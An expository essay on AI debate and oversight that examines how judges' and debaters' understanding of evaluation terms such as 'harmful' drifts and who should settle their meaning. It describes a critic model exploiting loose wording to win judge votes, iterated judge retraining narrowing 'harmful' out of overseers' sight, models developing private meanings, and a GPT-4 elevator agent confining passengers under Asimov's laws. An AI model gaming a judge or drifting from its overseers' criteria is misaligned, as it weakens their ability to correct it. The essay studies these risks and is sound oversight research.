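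A judge's low confidence is only a partial guide to when to decline to give a verdict. In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, people's judgments after a debate were 61.3% accurate overall and 75.0% accurate when their confidence was at least 85 out of 100. Keeping only those confident judgments would have left more than 70% of the cases undecided. Many of the cases kept might still have been verbal disputes, because a judge who hasn't noticed a second meaning has no reason to feel unsure.

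Several judges may notice more than a single judge would, if each writes down what they took the question to mean before they talk to each other. Discussion can hide differences in how they understood it. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority changed their answers during discussion 25.1% of the time, compared with 8.2% for those in the majority. When the panel had to reach agreement, 53.8% of minority judges gave way. If one of three judges understood "safe" differently, the organisers need to find out before the panel reaches a unanimous verdict.

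## What happens when the meaning of a term drifts?

A single judge's understanding of a term can also change over time. If a judge understands "safe" one way in March and another way in September, the verdicts from those months may conflict even though the judge's beliefs about the answers never changed.

### A definition that leaves out the cause

Researchers in machine learning call changes like this concept drift. Cerqueira, Gomes and colleagues (2026), in *A Framework for Evaluating and Benchmarking Concept Drift Detection Methods*, define it as a change over time in the joint distribution of cases *X* and labels *y*. *Virtual drift* is a change in the distribution of cases. For example, if users start asking more questions about explosives, a judge will call more answers harmful without changing its standard. *Real drift* is a change in *p*(*y* | *X*), the probability of a label given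 the case, as when the judge becomes less likely to call the same answer harmful.

Real drift can come from a change in what a word means, but also from a change of belief. To see why, suppose the label depends only on what the judge believes about a case. Then

*p*(*y* | *x*) = Σ<sub>*b*</sub> *p*(*b* | *x*) *p*(*y* | *b*),

where *b* ranges over the things the judge might believe about case *x*. The factor *p*(*b* | *x*) describes the judge's beliefs, and *p*(*y* | *b*) describes how the judge uses the label.

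Suppose an answer recommends a dose of a painkiller. The judge calls an answer harmful whenever it believes the advice is dangerous, which for this answer is 90% of the time. A year later, it calls the same answer harmful only 60% of the time. New evidence may have persuaded the judge that the dose is often fine, so that it believes in the danger only 60% of the time. Or its beliefs may be unchanged, but it now applies "harmful" to only two-thirds of the answers it believes are dangerous (0.9 × 2/3 = 0.6), because it sometimes withholds the label when an answer carries a warning. The earlier and later judges have a substantive dispute about the drug in the first case and a verbal dispute about "harmful" in the second, but someone who sees only the labels can't tell which it is.

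### Within a debate, across training, over the years

Both debaters can change what they mean by a term in the same way during a debate. They may start by arguing over whether a bridge is safe for lorries and end by arguing over whether it passed its inspection, while still using the word "safe". A copy of a debater saved in the first round would explain the word differently from the live debater, so cross-examination could reveal the change if either side chose to ask.

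People often make temporary agreements about words. When two people repeatedly describe the same abstract shapes to each other, a long description of an orange dinosaur soon becomes "the dinosaur". Wang, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific*, call such an agreement a *pact*. It belongs to one pair of speakers, who can renegotiate it. They reserve *convention* for a usage that a whole community shares and keeps.

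Training changes a model over days or months, and any change stays in the model's parameters and affects every later debate. Cross-examination is less useful here because a copy of the model saved at the start of a debate already uses the term in the new way.

Over years, a whole community can change how it uses a word. Pluto stopped being a planet in 2006 because astronomers adopted a new definition, after finding other objects of about its size. A judge who kept the old sense would now be wrong to call Pluto a planet. In training, though, the judge who needs correcting is usually the one who has moved away from the overseers' sense.

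### Models that come to sound alike

Models grow more alike when they talk to each other, though this does not always involve a change in meaning. Parfenova, Denzler and Pfeffer (2025), in *Emergent Convergence in Multi-Agent LLM Annotation*, simulated 7,500 discussions among groups of two, three or five models. Each model read an online comment and proposed a short label for its theme, a task social scientists call inductive coding. The models then revised their labels over one to five rounds, and their wording generally became more similar. In one discussion, the five opening labels included "Criticizing Enabling Culture", "Compassionate Condemnation" and "Misguided Compassion", and all five models finished with "Exasperated Urban Compassion Fatigue & Policy Critique".

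The team also represented the labels as points in a space where similar meanings lie close together, and estimated how many independent directions the points varied in. The estimate fell from 7.66 to 0.42 with five models and from 7.94 to 0.64 with three, but only from 13.55 to 13.11 with two. AI debate usually has two debaters, who are also rewarded for disagreeing, so the same narrowing may not happen there.

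The experiment also doesn't show that any word changed its meaning. The models may have reassessed the comment or copied each other. To test for a change in meaning, the researchers would have had to show the models a fresh set of comments before and after the discussion and ask which ones fitted a label such as "Misguided Compassion".

In *The Social Laboratory*, Reza (2025) had two copies of a small Llama model debate 362 topics from a Reddit forum, one as an analyst concerned with evidence and the other as an ethicist. The average similarity of their final positions was 0.880 after three rounds and 0.892 after seven, where 1 means identical. When pairs of another model were told to be contrarian, they converged less, although a moderator who tried to build consensus brought them closer. These results show at most that opinions converged. Two texts on the same topic share much of their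 vocabulary, so they can score high on such a measure even when they disagree.

Shared wording is especially weak evidence of shared meaning when the speakers are copies of one model. Wang, Mishra and colleagues compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with 42 pairs of people playing the shape-describing game. They also compared descriptions of the same shape by players from different pairs, who had no history together. Among people, the overlap in wording was clearly lower without a shared history. The GPT-5 agents used almost the same wording whether or not they had played together, so the similarity probably came from their common training and the task.

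Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, found signs of agreement forming between models in a communication game. Pairs of models and pairs of people became briefer, more accurate and more consistent as they played, but pairs of one person and one model did not. If debates work the same way, two debaters could settle into a usage that a human judge fails to pick up.

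### What training can do to a word

Training rewards debaters for persuading the judge, so it can change what a term means without anyone intending it. Suppose a judge calls an answer harmful if it expects the answer to hurt at least 5% of the people who follow it. Debaters who defend answers learn that they can sometimes win at 5.5% by arguing that so small a risk isn't really harm. Their opponents argue the opposite, but the threshold will still shift if one side's argument persuades the judge slightly more often. The developers then train a new judge on the old one's verdicts, and it learns a threshold of 5.5%. If each new judge raises the threshold by a tenth of its previous value, it will be nearly 10% after seven generations. Each judge will agree with its predecessor about almost every answer, so comparing only neighbouring generations would reveal little of the change.

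By then, the debaters and the judge all use "harmful" in a narrower sense than the overseers do. When everyone accepts that an answer is "not harmful", their agreement is only verbal. Neither debater has a reason to point this out, because the judge decides the reward and would regard the overseers' sense as a mistake.

This whole sequence remains untested in debate training. Kenton and colleagues kept their judge frozen, so its earlier verdicts couldn't affect later ones. But their critic learned to exploit loose wording, for example by objecting that a mathematics problem didn't specify whether its numbers had to be real or could be complex. Such objections occasionally won some of the judge's eight votes but rarely a majority. The critic learned to do this even when instructed to confirm correct solutions and criticise only serious flaws.

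Some other systems already retrain the judge. *J-Zero* (2026) trains its judge on labels that the system generates itself. The researchers checked these labels against the preferences of Claude Opus 4.8, which matched them more than 60% of the time at every stage for one of the two kinds of response pair. In *VeriFine* (2026), people helped recalibrate the judge between rounds, and its scores reached a correlation of 0.82 with human scores. The human check is better protection against drift, because two model judges may drift in the same way. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) warns that when models evaluate each other's evaluations, they can become consistent with one another while moving away from human judgment.

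Small shifts in meaning may matter more than one would expect. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, a slightly unreliable judge can disproportionately reduce the accuracy of what is learned through debate. A judge who occasionally used "harmful" in another sense would be unreliable in this way.

The clearest evidence that training can change what a sentence conveys comes from *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language* (Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman, 2020). A speaker model described one of two cartoon scenes to a listener model, and both earned a reward if the listener picked the right scene. In one version, the speaker could only choose among captions that people had written for the target scene, so every message was true and in good English. When the researchers trained the listener and only the part of the speaker that chose captions, the listener picked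 correctly 88% of the time and people did so 92% of the time. When they also trained the way both models processed images, the listener improved to 96% and people fell to 88%.

In one game, the speaker model chose "Mike has a hat", which was true of both scenes. A person could only guess, but the listener model picked the right scene. The two models had come to treat the sentence as meaning more than it does in English, perhaps that the hat was yellow or that the picture was darker. This is drift in meaning rather than opinion, because people and the listener could all accept the sentence as true but learn different things from it. Opposing debaters have less reason to develop a private code with each other, but a debater could develop one with a judge that is repeatedly retrained.

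Training can also affect the reasoning that a model writes before it answers. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, measure the drift of a model π as

LD(π) = E<sub>*x*</sub>[*D*<sub>KL</sub>(*P*(· | *x*) ‖ π(· | *x*))],

the average divergence between human language *P* and the model's output across prompts *x*. They prove that this quantity has no upper limit when training rewards only correct final answers, but does have one when training imitates example texts. In one of their examples, a small model's reasoning confuses the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Separate training runs from the same starting model also drifted in different ways.

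The theorem gives the amount of drift that training permits, but it doesn't predict how much will occur. The measure also counts every departure from human text, including a correct answer to a question that people usually get wrong. A debater has to write arguments that a judge can follow, which should keep its public language closer to normal. The judge doesn't need to follow its private reasoning, so a developer who reads that reasoning to find out what the debater means by "harmful" may find the word used in an unfamiliar way there too.

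Lazaridou and colleagues also tried training the listener beforehand and then keeping it fixed. One speaker's success with people rose from 81% to 86%, but another's fell from 71% to 68%. The first speaker still did better with the fixed listener, at 93%, than with people. Freezing a judge may similarly keep its understanding of terms from changing without stopping debaters from learning its peculiarities. Another remedy is to train on many tasks at once, so that a private meaning that helps with one task causes mistakes in others. *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift* (Jacob, Lewis and Andreas, 2021) proved that this eliminates drift in a family of simple signalling games, and found that it reduced drift in a complex strategy game.

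### Graders who revise their standards

People's standards can change within a single session. In *Who Validates the Validators?*, Shankar and colleagues (2024) watched nine developers grade language model outputs and called the changes they saw *criteria drift*. Two participants required the entities that a model extracted from a text to be proper nouns. At first they failed any output with an exception, but after seeing how much the outputs varied, both wanted to pass any output whose entities were mostly proper nouns. They could tell which words were proper nouns all along, so they seem to have changed how they applied the standard rather than what they believed about the outputs.

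Participants also added criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output. One participant twice gave a bad grade only to be consistent with earlier grades, which would make a standard look more stable than it was. Shankar and colleagues doubt that criteria would settle with more time, because the criteria depend on the outputs that people happen to be grading. *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (2024) raises the related question of whether people's criteria really change or whether people are only responding to the examples in front of them.

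People can add a criterion without changing the standard they are applying. In *Who's Keeping Score?* (2026), a participant who was scoring cases partly by blood loss added age as a criterion after noticing that losing blood is more serious for children. The participant may have meant to measure seriousness all along and only then found a better rule for it. Participants in that study seldom deleted criteria. *ValiAssist* (2026), which is about checking feedback on students' programs, points out that criteria can accumulate until some conflict.

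Graders may also start using a term differently without revising its definition. In *Plausibility as Failure*, Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025) had people evaluate chatbots over three rounds. The evaluators often confused correctness with relevance or consistency, and relied more on fluent presentation as the tasks became denser. But the researchers changed the tasks and the scoring forms between rounds, so we can't tell whether the evaluators came to mean something different by "correct".

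### One hundred fixed cases

Keeping the cases the same removes that problem. Li (2026) tested this in *Who Drifted* on AI judges that monitor the quality of other AI systems. The current judge regularly rescored items from a fixed set of 200 that already had human scores. When a newer Gemini model replaced the judge, the method detected the change in all 60 runs on one dataset and in 50 of 60 on another. With 50 items and less frequent rescoring, it detected the change in only 4 of 60 runs on each dataset.

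Rescoring shows that a judge has changed but not why. In another test, Li kept the same model but told it to reserve the top score for flawless work. Its scores for the overall quality of summaries fell by an average of 0.23 on a scale from 0 to 1. Its standard had almost certainly changed, since the model and the summaries were the same. The newer Gemini model could have had different standards, different beliefs about the items, or both, and rescoring would set off the same alarm in each case.

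Questions that avoid the disputed term can help separate these. As an invented example, suppose developers keep 100 answers and have an earlier and a later judge label each one:

| | Later judge: harmful | Later judge: not harmful | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier judge: harmful | 49 | 11 | 60 |
| Earlier judge: not harmful | 3 | 37 | 40 |
| Total | 52 | 48 | 100 |

The number of harmful answers fell by only eight, but 14 labels changed. The developers ask both judges about those 14 answers without using "harmful" or any synonym. They ask whether someone who followed the answer would be injured and how badly, whether it would upset them, and how many people would follow it.

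The judges' replies match on nine answers. For these, the judges seem to agree about the consequences and differ only over the label, which suggests that usage has changed. If eight of the nine would cause distress but no physical injury, the later judge has probably stopped counting distress as harm. On the other five answers the judges expect different consequences, so they may disagree at least partly about facts. The developers can tell both judges to assume the same consequences and label these five again. If the labels now match, different beliefs explain the change. If some still differ, the judges also use "harm" differently.

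This requires access to the earlier judge. Developers can save a model, but a human judge would have to answer the questions at the time of the original verdict. Some of the 14 changes may also be noise. In Li's comparison, the old and new judges gave identical scores to as few as 63% of the items on one criterion, though their average scores were close. Developers should therefore run each judge several times to see how many labels change by chance.

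A vague question can still produce matching replies, as it did with Nina and Leo, and the meaning of "injured" could drift along with that of "harmful". The 86 unchanged labels may also hide differences, since two judges can call an answer harmful for different reasons. The same questions would be worth asking about a sample of those labels.

A small set can miss rare changes. If a new usage affects 1% of answers, a random set of 100 has about a 37% chance of containing none of them (0.99<sup>100</sup>). An old set may also lack some kinds of answer entirely, such as reports from coding agents. If the set leaks into training, a judge could learn to label the set's cases as before while using the word differently elsewhere.

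Finally, the overseers' own standard may change. Li recommends refreshing the human labels periodically for this reason. But overseers who have read years of the judge's verdicts may have picked up its narrower sense of "harmful", and the new reference labels would then reflect that sense. Developers can guard against this by keeping the old labels and the overseers' answers to the questions that avoid the word, so they can still see what changed.

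## Who decides what the evaluation criteria mean?

If a judge's sense of "harmful" has drifted, developers can correct it only once somebody has decided what the word should mean. That decision is about a word, but it affects how the trained model behaves.

Chalmers points out that whether an act breaks the law may depend on what "murder" covers, and whether a couple has certain rights may depend on what counts as a "marriage". In a Monty Python sketch, a man who has paid five pounds for an argument complains that the other man is only contradicting him. The two men may agree about everything they have said to each other, but they can't tell whether the customer got what he paid for until they settle what an "argument" is.

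Words such as "torture" and "terrorism" also carry condemnation. A philosopher can easily distinguish two senses of "torture", but a community that decides to call an act torture may come to see the act very differently. Chalmers concludes that what we *ought* to count as torture can be a serious practical question.

### Arguing about how to use a word

The philosophers David Plunkett and Timothy Sundell call an argument over such a question a *metalinguistic negotiation*. In *Varieties of Metalinguistic Negotiation* (2023), they define it as a dispute in which speakers appear to use a term in conflicting ways to express views about how that term should be used. The speakers may never say that they are discussing a word.

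One example is an argument on sports radio about whether the racehorse Secretariat was one of the greatest athletes of the twentieth century. The speakers can agree about every race the horse ran and still disagree about whether a horse can be an "athlete". They may care about this because of their views on how people should treat animals, or on which human achievements deserve special recognition.

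Plunkett and Sundell distinguish a negotiation over what a word should mean from a dispute over how people actually use it. The campers who wanted the "plain honest English" sense of "round" could have settled their argument by studying English speakers. A negotiation can continue after everyone knows how the word is used. Two people can know the definition of "planet" that astronomers adopted in 2006 and still argue about Pluto, because one of them rejects the definition. In *Contested Metalinguistic Negotiation*, Rudolph (2023) uses this persistence to separate negotiations from merely verbal disputes, which end once the parties discover that they mean different things.

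Philosophers have long discussed a missionary and a cannibal who apply the moral word "good" to very different things. *Disagreement and the Semantics of Normative and Evaluative Terms* (Plunkett and Sundell, 2013) argues that their apparent disagreement doesn't show that they mean the same thing by "good". They could mean different things and still have a real disagreement about how to use the word.

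One could object that people who argue about harm care about harm, not vocabulary. Plunkett and Sundell can accept much of this, because they think one exchange often expresses several disagreements, and the one about the word may not be the most important.

### When one side says it is a matter of fact

Rudolph studies disputes in which the parties also disagree about what kind of dispute they are having. Her main example is the dispute over the 1619 Project, a 2019 collection of essays in the *New York Times Magazine* that places slavery at the centre of US history. In it, Nikole Hannah-Jones wrote that protecting slavery was one of the colonists' primary reasons for declaring independence. A group of historians asked for corrections, objecting that many colonists opposed slavery and calling the errors "matters of verifiable fact". The project's defenders called the claim a legitimate interpretation.

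Even if both sides agree about what each colonist thought, they can disagree about how many colonists must share a motive before it counts as a reason of "the colonists". Hannah-Jones later changed the phrase to "some of the colonists", and the magazine presented the change as a clarification, not a correction.

Rudolph represents what is still open in a conversation as a set of pairs (*w*, *i*). Each *w* is a way the world might be, and each *i* is an interpretation that gives every word a meaning. When the speakers accept a sentence, they remove every pair where the sentence, interpreted by *i*, is false at *w*. If they already agree on all the relevant facts, an assertion can only remove interpretations. A debater who says "The answer was harmful" in that situation is therefore proposing a way to use "harmful".

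An absurd claim isn't defensible just because it reflects a choice of meaning. Rudolph imagines someone who says that Sam, an adult US citizen, isn't an "eligible voter" because she owns no land. The speaker knows the law but rejects its definition. Rudolph accepts that this is a dispute about interpretation. But an interpretation can be bad because it departs from common usage without a good reason, makes moral wrongs harder to recognise, or cuts across useful scientific categories. The speaker may also have adopted it in bad faith.

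The philosopher Herman Cappelen objects instead that such accounts imply that speakers are too often wrong about their own conversations. Rudolph replies that when one party calls a dispute factual and the other calls it interpretive, at least one of them must be wrong. This reply works well when the parties disagree about what kind of dispute they are having, but it supports the analysis less when both insist that they are arguing about facts.

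AI debaters have a reason to insist that a dispute over what a criterion means is factual. Rudolph suggests that people sometimes call a dispute factual to convey that nobody should consider the other interpretation. She compares this to a parent who tells a child jumping on a bed, "We don't jump on the bed in our house." A debater that presents its own reading of "harmful" as a fact may persuade the judge that there is no other reading to consider.

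### An accurate answer that upset someone

Suppose a woman asks a chatbot how likely her father is to survive a severe stroke. The chatbot gives her accurate figures, which are grim. She sleeps badly for a week, but she also uses the figures to plan his care. Alice and Bob agree on these facts. Alice says the answer was harmful, because it caused serious distress. Bob says it was not harmful, because it left the woman better off overall.

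If a developer calls this dispute verbal and discards the case, the model's existing habits will determine how it responds when the next worried relative asks. If Alice wins, training will push the model towards withholding or softening such figures.

Recording Alice's win as a discovery would also be a mistake, because the debate revealed nothing new about what happened to the woman. A researcher who later found the label "harmful" might count this among the cases in which a chatbot's advice injured someone. A more useful record would include the facts both debaters accepted, the reading of "harmful" the judge applied, and who chose that reading.

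The method of elimination can show whether Alice and Bob disagree about anything besides the word "harmful". The judge bars the word and asks whether the chatbot should have given the woman the figures. If Alice and Bob both say yes, the word matters only because the developer's policy uses it, and the developer could rewrite the policy. If they disagree, they have a substantive dispute about how to treat people in distress.

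Debaters have little reason to work towards a reading both could accept. Plunkett and Sundell contrast the radio argument with one between two restaurant owners deciding whether to call their chili "spicy" on the menu. The owners want to agree because they have a business to run. The radio speakers may be trying to impress the listeners, without expecting to persuade each other. Debaters who earn their reward from a judge are in a similar position. Plunkett and Sundell also mention speakers who argue over a word to intimidate an opponent, or to promote a moral view without having to defend it openly.

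### A neutral person who rules on wording

The OpenAI team had a milder version of this problem with its underspecified physics questions. The ambiguity mostly came from the experimental set-up, so the team didn't want debaters to argue about what a question meant. It added a question-definer, whom debaters could ask about the wording of the original problem.

The question-definer saw only these questions, not the debate. They could read other problems from the same set to learn the book's usual assumptions, but could not see the answer to the problem under debate. They were supposed to know about as much physics as the judge.

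A question-definer who hasn't seen the debate can't easily tell which ruling would help which side, which protects against favouritism. This works well when the question's author meant something definite by it. In a physics book, for example, the neighbouring problems are good evidence of what the author meant. But whoever wrote "avoid harmful answers" in a policy may never have considered whether accurate figures that upset a relative count as harmful. The question-definer would then be making policy without knowing what depended on the ruling.

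Debaters could also influence the ruling by choosing which question to ask. Alice might ask, "Does harm include serious psychological suffering?" Bob might ask, "Does it harm people to tell them the truth when they have asked for it?" A sensible person could answer yes to Alice and no to Bob, which would leave the dispute unresolved.

### Asking which answer is better

The OpenAI team also stopped asking judges whether claims were true and instead asked which of two answers was better. It illustrated the difficulty with truth using the sentence "The King of France is bald". France has no king, so it is unclear whether the sentence is false or neither true nor false. A judge can avoid that issue by preferring the answer that points out that there is no king. Irving and colleagues had already partly made this change by asking for the most useful true statement, which lets a careful answer about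 the squirrel beat a plain "yes".

The ambiguity is then in the word "better". The chatbot could have given the woman exact figures, which would have been more informative, or said gently that the outlook was poor and offered to explain more, which would have been kinder. Alice and Bob could repeat their argument over which answer is better, and they would have more to disagree about, because "harmful" limited them to the answer's bad effects.

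### Following ordinary or expert usage

Developers could instead tell judges to use "harmful" as most English speakers do, or as some group of experts does. Debaters could then investigate what the word means as a factual question rather than negotiate it. Rudolph describes two people who argue about whether Buffalo, New York, is in the Midwest. If both mean to follow the US government's official regions, they can settle the argument by looking up the answer. Following public usage also makes it harder for a company to adopt a convenient private definition.

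But usage often doesn't settle the disputed cases. In a 2019 survey that Rudolph cites, 40% of respondents counted Buffalo as part of the Midwest. Experts don't always settle them either, because they use words for different purposes. A tomato is a fruit to a botanist and a vegetable to a cook. A toxicologist, a psychologist and a lawyer might each draw the boundary of "harm" in a different place, so a developer who defers to experts still has to choose which ones.

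Common usage can also be morally wrong. The law and most speakers once excluded forced sex within marriage from the meaning of "rape". Activists rejected that usage, and Rudolph argues that they would have been right to ignore the objection that they were misusing the word.

### Judges who read the same rules differently

AI companies increasingly write down their evaluation criteria. This lets outsiders see and criticise the criteria, and lets developers give every judge the same text, though judges can interpret it differently.

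In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) tested this with OpenAI's model specification, a long document about how its models should behave. They generated requests that forced a model to trade one value against another, and collected responses from five OpenAI models. They then gave Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the whole specification and had each judge whether the responses complied with it.

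Across 5,000 responses, Claude flagged 48.1% as problematic, o3 flagged 35.5% and Gemini flagged 36.5%. Claude agreed with o3 on 67.5% of responses and with Gemini on 72.4%, while o3 and Gemini agreed on 76.8%. These figures average about 72%, which sounds better than it is. Judges who each flagged 40% of responses at random would agree 52% of the time, because 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52. Fleiss' kappa, a measure that corrects for chance, compares the actual improvement over 52% with the largest possible one:

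(0.72 − 0.52) / (1 − 0.52) ≈ 0.42.

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance. Judges would probably agree more often about everyday requests, since Zhang and colleagues chose difficult ones. The models are from 2025, and newer ones may interpret the text more similarly.

Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different interpretations rather than oversights. In one case, a parent asked for a home science curriculum that left out evolution and climate change, and the model wrote one. o3 judged that the response complied because it contained no scientific falsehoods. Claude judged that it didn't, because leaving out two well-established theories sacrificed factual accuracy. The judges agreed on what the curriculum contained but differed over whether a set of true statements can violate a requirement to be factual.

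Another disagreement was about which of two principles should take priority, so defining a word more precisely wouldn't settle it. A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in modern slang and emojis, and the model refused. Gemini defended the refusal under a principle that lets the model politely push back on requests that go against the user's interests. Claude objected that another part of the specification lets users transform their own material.

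None of the three judges was consistently stricter than the others across the examples, so developers can't resolve the disagreements by adjusting for one judge's severity. They can use the disagreements to find passages that need rewriting. Differences between the models' responses are also informative. A majority of the judges faulted all five OpenAI models 0.7% of the time when the models responded to a request in similar ways, and 9.7% of the time when their responses differed most. Zhang and colleagues think such cases often expose a contradiction or an ambiguity in the specification, although five models could also all break a clear rule.

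### Rules that make agreement easy

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) tested whether AI judges agree on how to apply individual rules. It used 56 rules adapted from the 2023 version of Claude's constitution, a list of principles that Anthropic used in training. Five open-weight models judged whether responses in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. The share was above 85% for two of those rules, one of which required a response to show "a desire solely for humanity's benefit".

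Requiring all five judges to agree is a demanding test. If each judge independently gave the less common verdict 13% of the time, the panel would split on about half of the conversations, because 0.87<sup>5</sup> is about 0.5. For the panel to split on 85% of them, each judge would have to give that verdict about 32% of the time, which is a much more serious problem.

He and colleagues also changed the form of the rules. The original constitution compared two responses on, for example, how much they supported freedom and equality, while the adapted rules require every response to support these values. A cake recipe's compliance with such a rule is hard to judge, whereas two recipes might tie under the original. The experiment may therefore exaggerate how much models would disagree about the original comparisons.

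The researchers borrowed two remedies from law. One was to tell every judge how to read a rule, for instance narrowly, by its text, or broadly, by its purpose. They tested 12 such strategies on the five rules that caused the most disagreement, and having a strategy usually made judges more consistent. But only a few strategies helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The other remedy was to rewrite the rules. Here one model judged each conversation 12 times, using a different strategy each time, and another model looked for wording that made the 12 verdicts agree. The researchers measured disagreement by entropy,

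*H* = −Σ<sub>*y*</sub> *P*(*y*) log<sub>2</sub> *P*(*y*),

where *P*(*y*) is the share of the 12 readings that give verdict *y*. For yes-or-no verdicts, *H* is 0 if all 12 agree, about 0.41 if one dissents, and 1 if they split evenly. The table shows the averages on 5,000 new conversations, with the rules shortened.

| Original rule | Revised rule | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|
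| Discourage and oppose torture, slavery and cruelty | Do not promote or condone them | 0.265 | 0.027 |
| Respect everyone's privacy, reputation and property | Do not infringe upon them | 0.345 | 0.096 |
| Respect freedom of thought, expression and religion | Contain nothing that violates it | 0.317 | 0.051 |
| Minimize overall threats to humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm | 0.413 | 0.033 |
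| Minimize long-term risks for humanity | Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks | 0.337 | 0.016 |

Disagreement almost disappeared, and most of the seven people who compared the wordings saw no substantial change in meaning. But the meaning of the first three rules did change. For example, judges could argue about whether a cake recipe complied with the original rule on torture, because a recipe doesn't oppose torture. The revised rule is easier to apply because it no longer requires a response to speak out against torture, so the recipe complies because it doesn't promote it.

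Anthropic may have wanted that all along, but the entropy can't show whether it did. A low value can mean the judges agreed that the responses complied or agreed that they didn't. He and his colleagues acknowledge that their method improves consistency but doesn't guarantee that a rule still means what its author intended. Developers who chose the wording that produced the most agreement could end up with a criterion nobody had decided to adopt.

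### Example cases and stated reasons

Developers can use labelled examples instead of a definition, because people who define "harmful" differently may still agree on how to label most answers. Courts use earlier decisions in a similar way. A label is more informative if it comes with a reason. Allen and Groth plan to ask human annotators who reject a statement whether they disagree with the facts or with the meaning of a term. Developers could ask the same question of people who label answers as harmful.

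An example is hard to apply when a new case resembles it only in some ways. OpenAI's specification includes an example in which the model should write a business plan for a tobacco company without raising moral concerns. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, all five OpenAI models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines cause more harm than good. The researchers consider this refusal inconsistent with the tobacco example, since both requests concern public health. But someone could reply that a business plan can be entirely truthful, while the essay would have to defend a false claim, and the example doesn't establish whether that difference matters more than the shared topic.

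An explanation of the example could show whether it applies to vaccines. If its purpose was to stop models from lecturing people who run legal businesses, it has little bearing on them. A judge who knows why a developer wants to avoid harm is also more likely to handle cases the developer didn't foresee. Anthropic moved toward this approach with the new constitution it published for Claude in January 2026, which replaces a list of separate principles with explanations of why Claude should act in certain ways.

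Reasons also give a judge more freedom, which can lead to surprising results. He and colleagues told GPT-4 that it was operating an elevator under Isaac Asimov's laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to let a human come to harm through inaction. A passenger told the model that the city was under lockdown because of a deadly virus. When a couple later asked to go to the lobby, it shut the doors and kept them inside for their own safety. It then released them, reasoning that holding them any longer would do more harm than good. Both decisions served a plausible purpose of the law.

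Anthropic kept firm rules for some high-stakes cases, where an unexpected interpretation could be very harmful. He et al. tested only rules from the older constitution, so their results don't show whether judges agree more when they have reasons to work from.

### Definitions made of more words

Each of these methods relies on language that someone has to interpret. Suppose a developer defines a harmful answer as one that causes "serious and lasting distress". Alice and Bob can argue about "serious" and "lasting". If the developer defines "lasting" as "continuing for at least a month", Alice and Bob can argue about whether distress that comes and goes is "continuing". According to a legal maxim that He and colleagues quote, "every application of a text to particular circumstances entails interpretation". This suggests that no set of definitions can be complete.

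The regress of definitions can end once the parties agree about the case they are judging. The woman slept badly for one week. If "lasting" means at least a month, her distress doesn't qualify, even if Alice and Bob disagree about whether distress that comes and goes would count. They can leave that question until a case depends on it, when the regress may start again.

Another reply is that definitions eventually reach bedrock concepts, but people can share such a concept and still disagree about what it applies to. A definition of "lasting" ends in days and weeks, which people count the same way, but a definition of "harmful" may end in something like "bad for a person" or "what we shouldn't do to people". Alice and Bob may understand these phrases equally well and still disagree about whether the chatbot should have given the figures.

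This makes moral terms the hardest to fix. The missionary and the cannibal may share a concept of "good" and disagree about what is good, or they may mean different things by the word and disagree about which usage to adopt. Philosophers haven't settled which description is right. Either way, a developer who faces the same problem with "harmful" would gain little from another definition, because the remaining disagreement is about what people should do.

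### Which decisions need someone with authority

Debate can still help with much of the work of choosing a criterion, because that work involves questions whose answers a judge can check. Debaters can gather evidence about how doctors or the public use "harmful". They can show what each reading would lead to, for example that one which counts distress as harm would flag 30 of 100 saved medical answers and one which doesn't would flag 12. They can also find earlier rulings that conflict with a proposed reading.

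Debate might also help expose bad faith. Rudolph mentions that Gordon Wood, one of the historians who criticised the 1619 Project, had reviewed a book that made a similar claim about the American Revolution without objecting to it. She notes that this might lead people to question his reasons for objecting later, though the motives on both sides were probably complex. Developers could have AI debaters swap positions. If each debater then adopts whichever sense of "harmful" suits its new side, the judge should give little weight to either debater's claim that only one sense is reasonable.

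Someone still has to decide how much distress is acceptable in exchange for accurate information, whose usage to follow, and when to depart from it. Evidence can improve these decisions, but a judge who votes on one debate has no mandate to make them for everyone who uses the model. But if nobody else decides, the judge's reading becomes the policy. Legislators also leave words vague, sometimes because it helps them agree on a law, but agencies and courts can clarify those words later and have to give public reasons. In AI training, He and colleagues find no comparable institution.

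Consulting the public doesn't settle what the criteria mean if people vote only on the wording. In an Anthropic project that He and colleagues discuss, about 1,000 US adults proposed more than 1,100 statements for a constitution and cast over 38,000 votes. The resulting principles included choosing the response that is "most acceptable". The voters had some say over the text, but what counted as acceptable depended on how the model applied it. Giving people a say over the meaning too would require asking them about cases, such as whether a chatbot should give grim figures to a worried relative.

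Who should decide also depends on who bears the consequences. The woman could reasonably decide that she wanted exact figures, and the chatbot could have asked her. A user who wants instructions for making a poison can't decide alone whether the answer would be harmful, because it might hurt other people. The developer has to decide what "harmful" means in such cases, within any legal limits, and should do so before a debater has an interest in the result.
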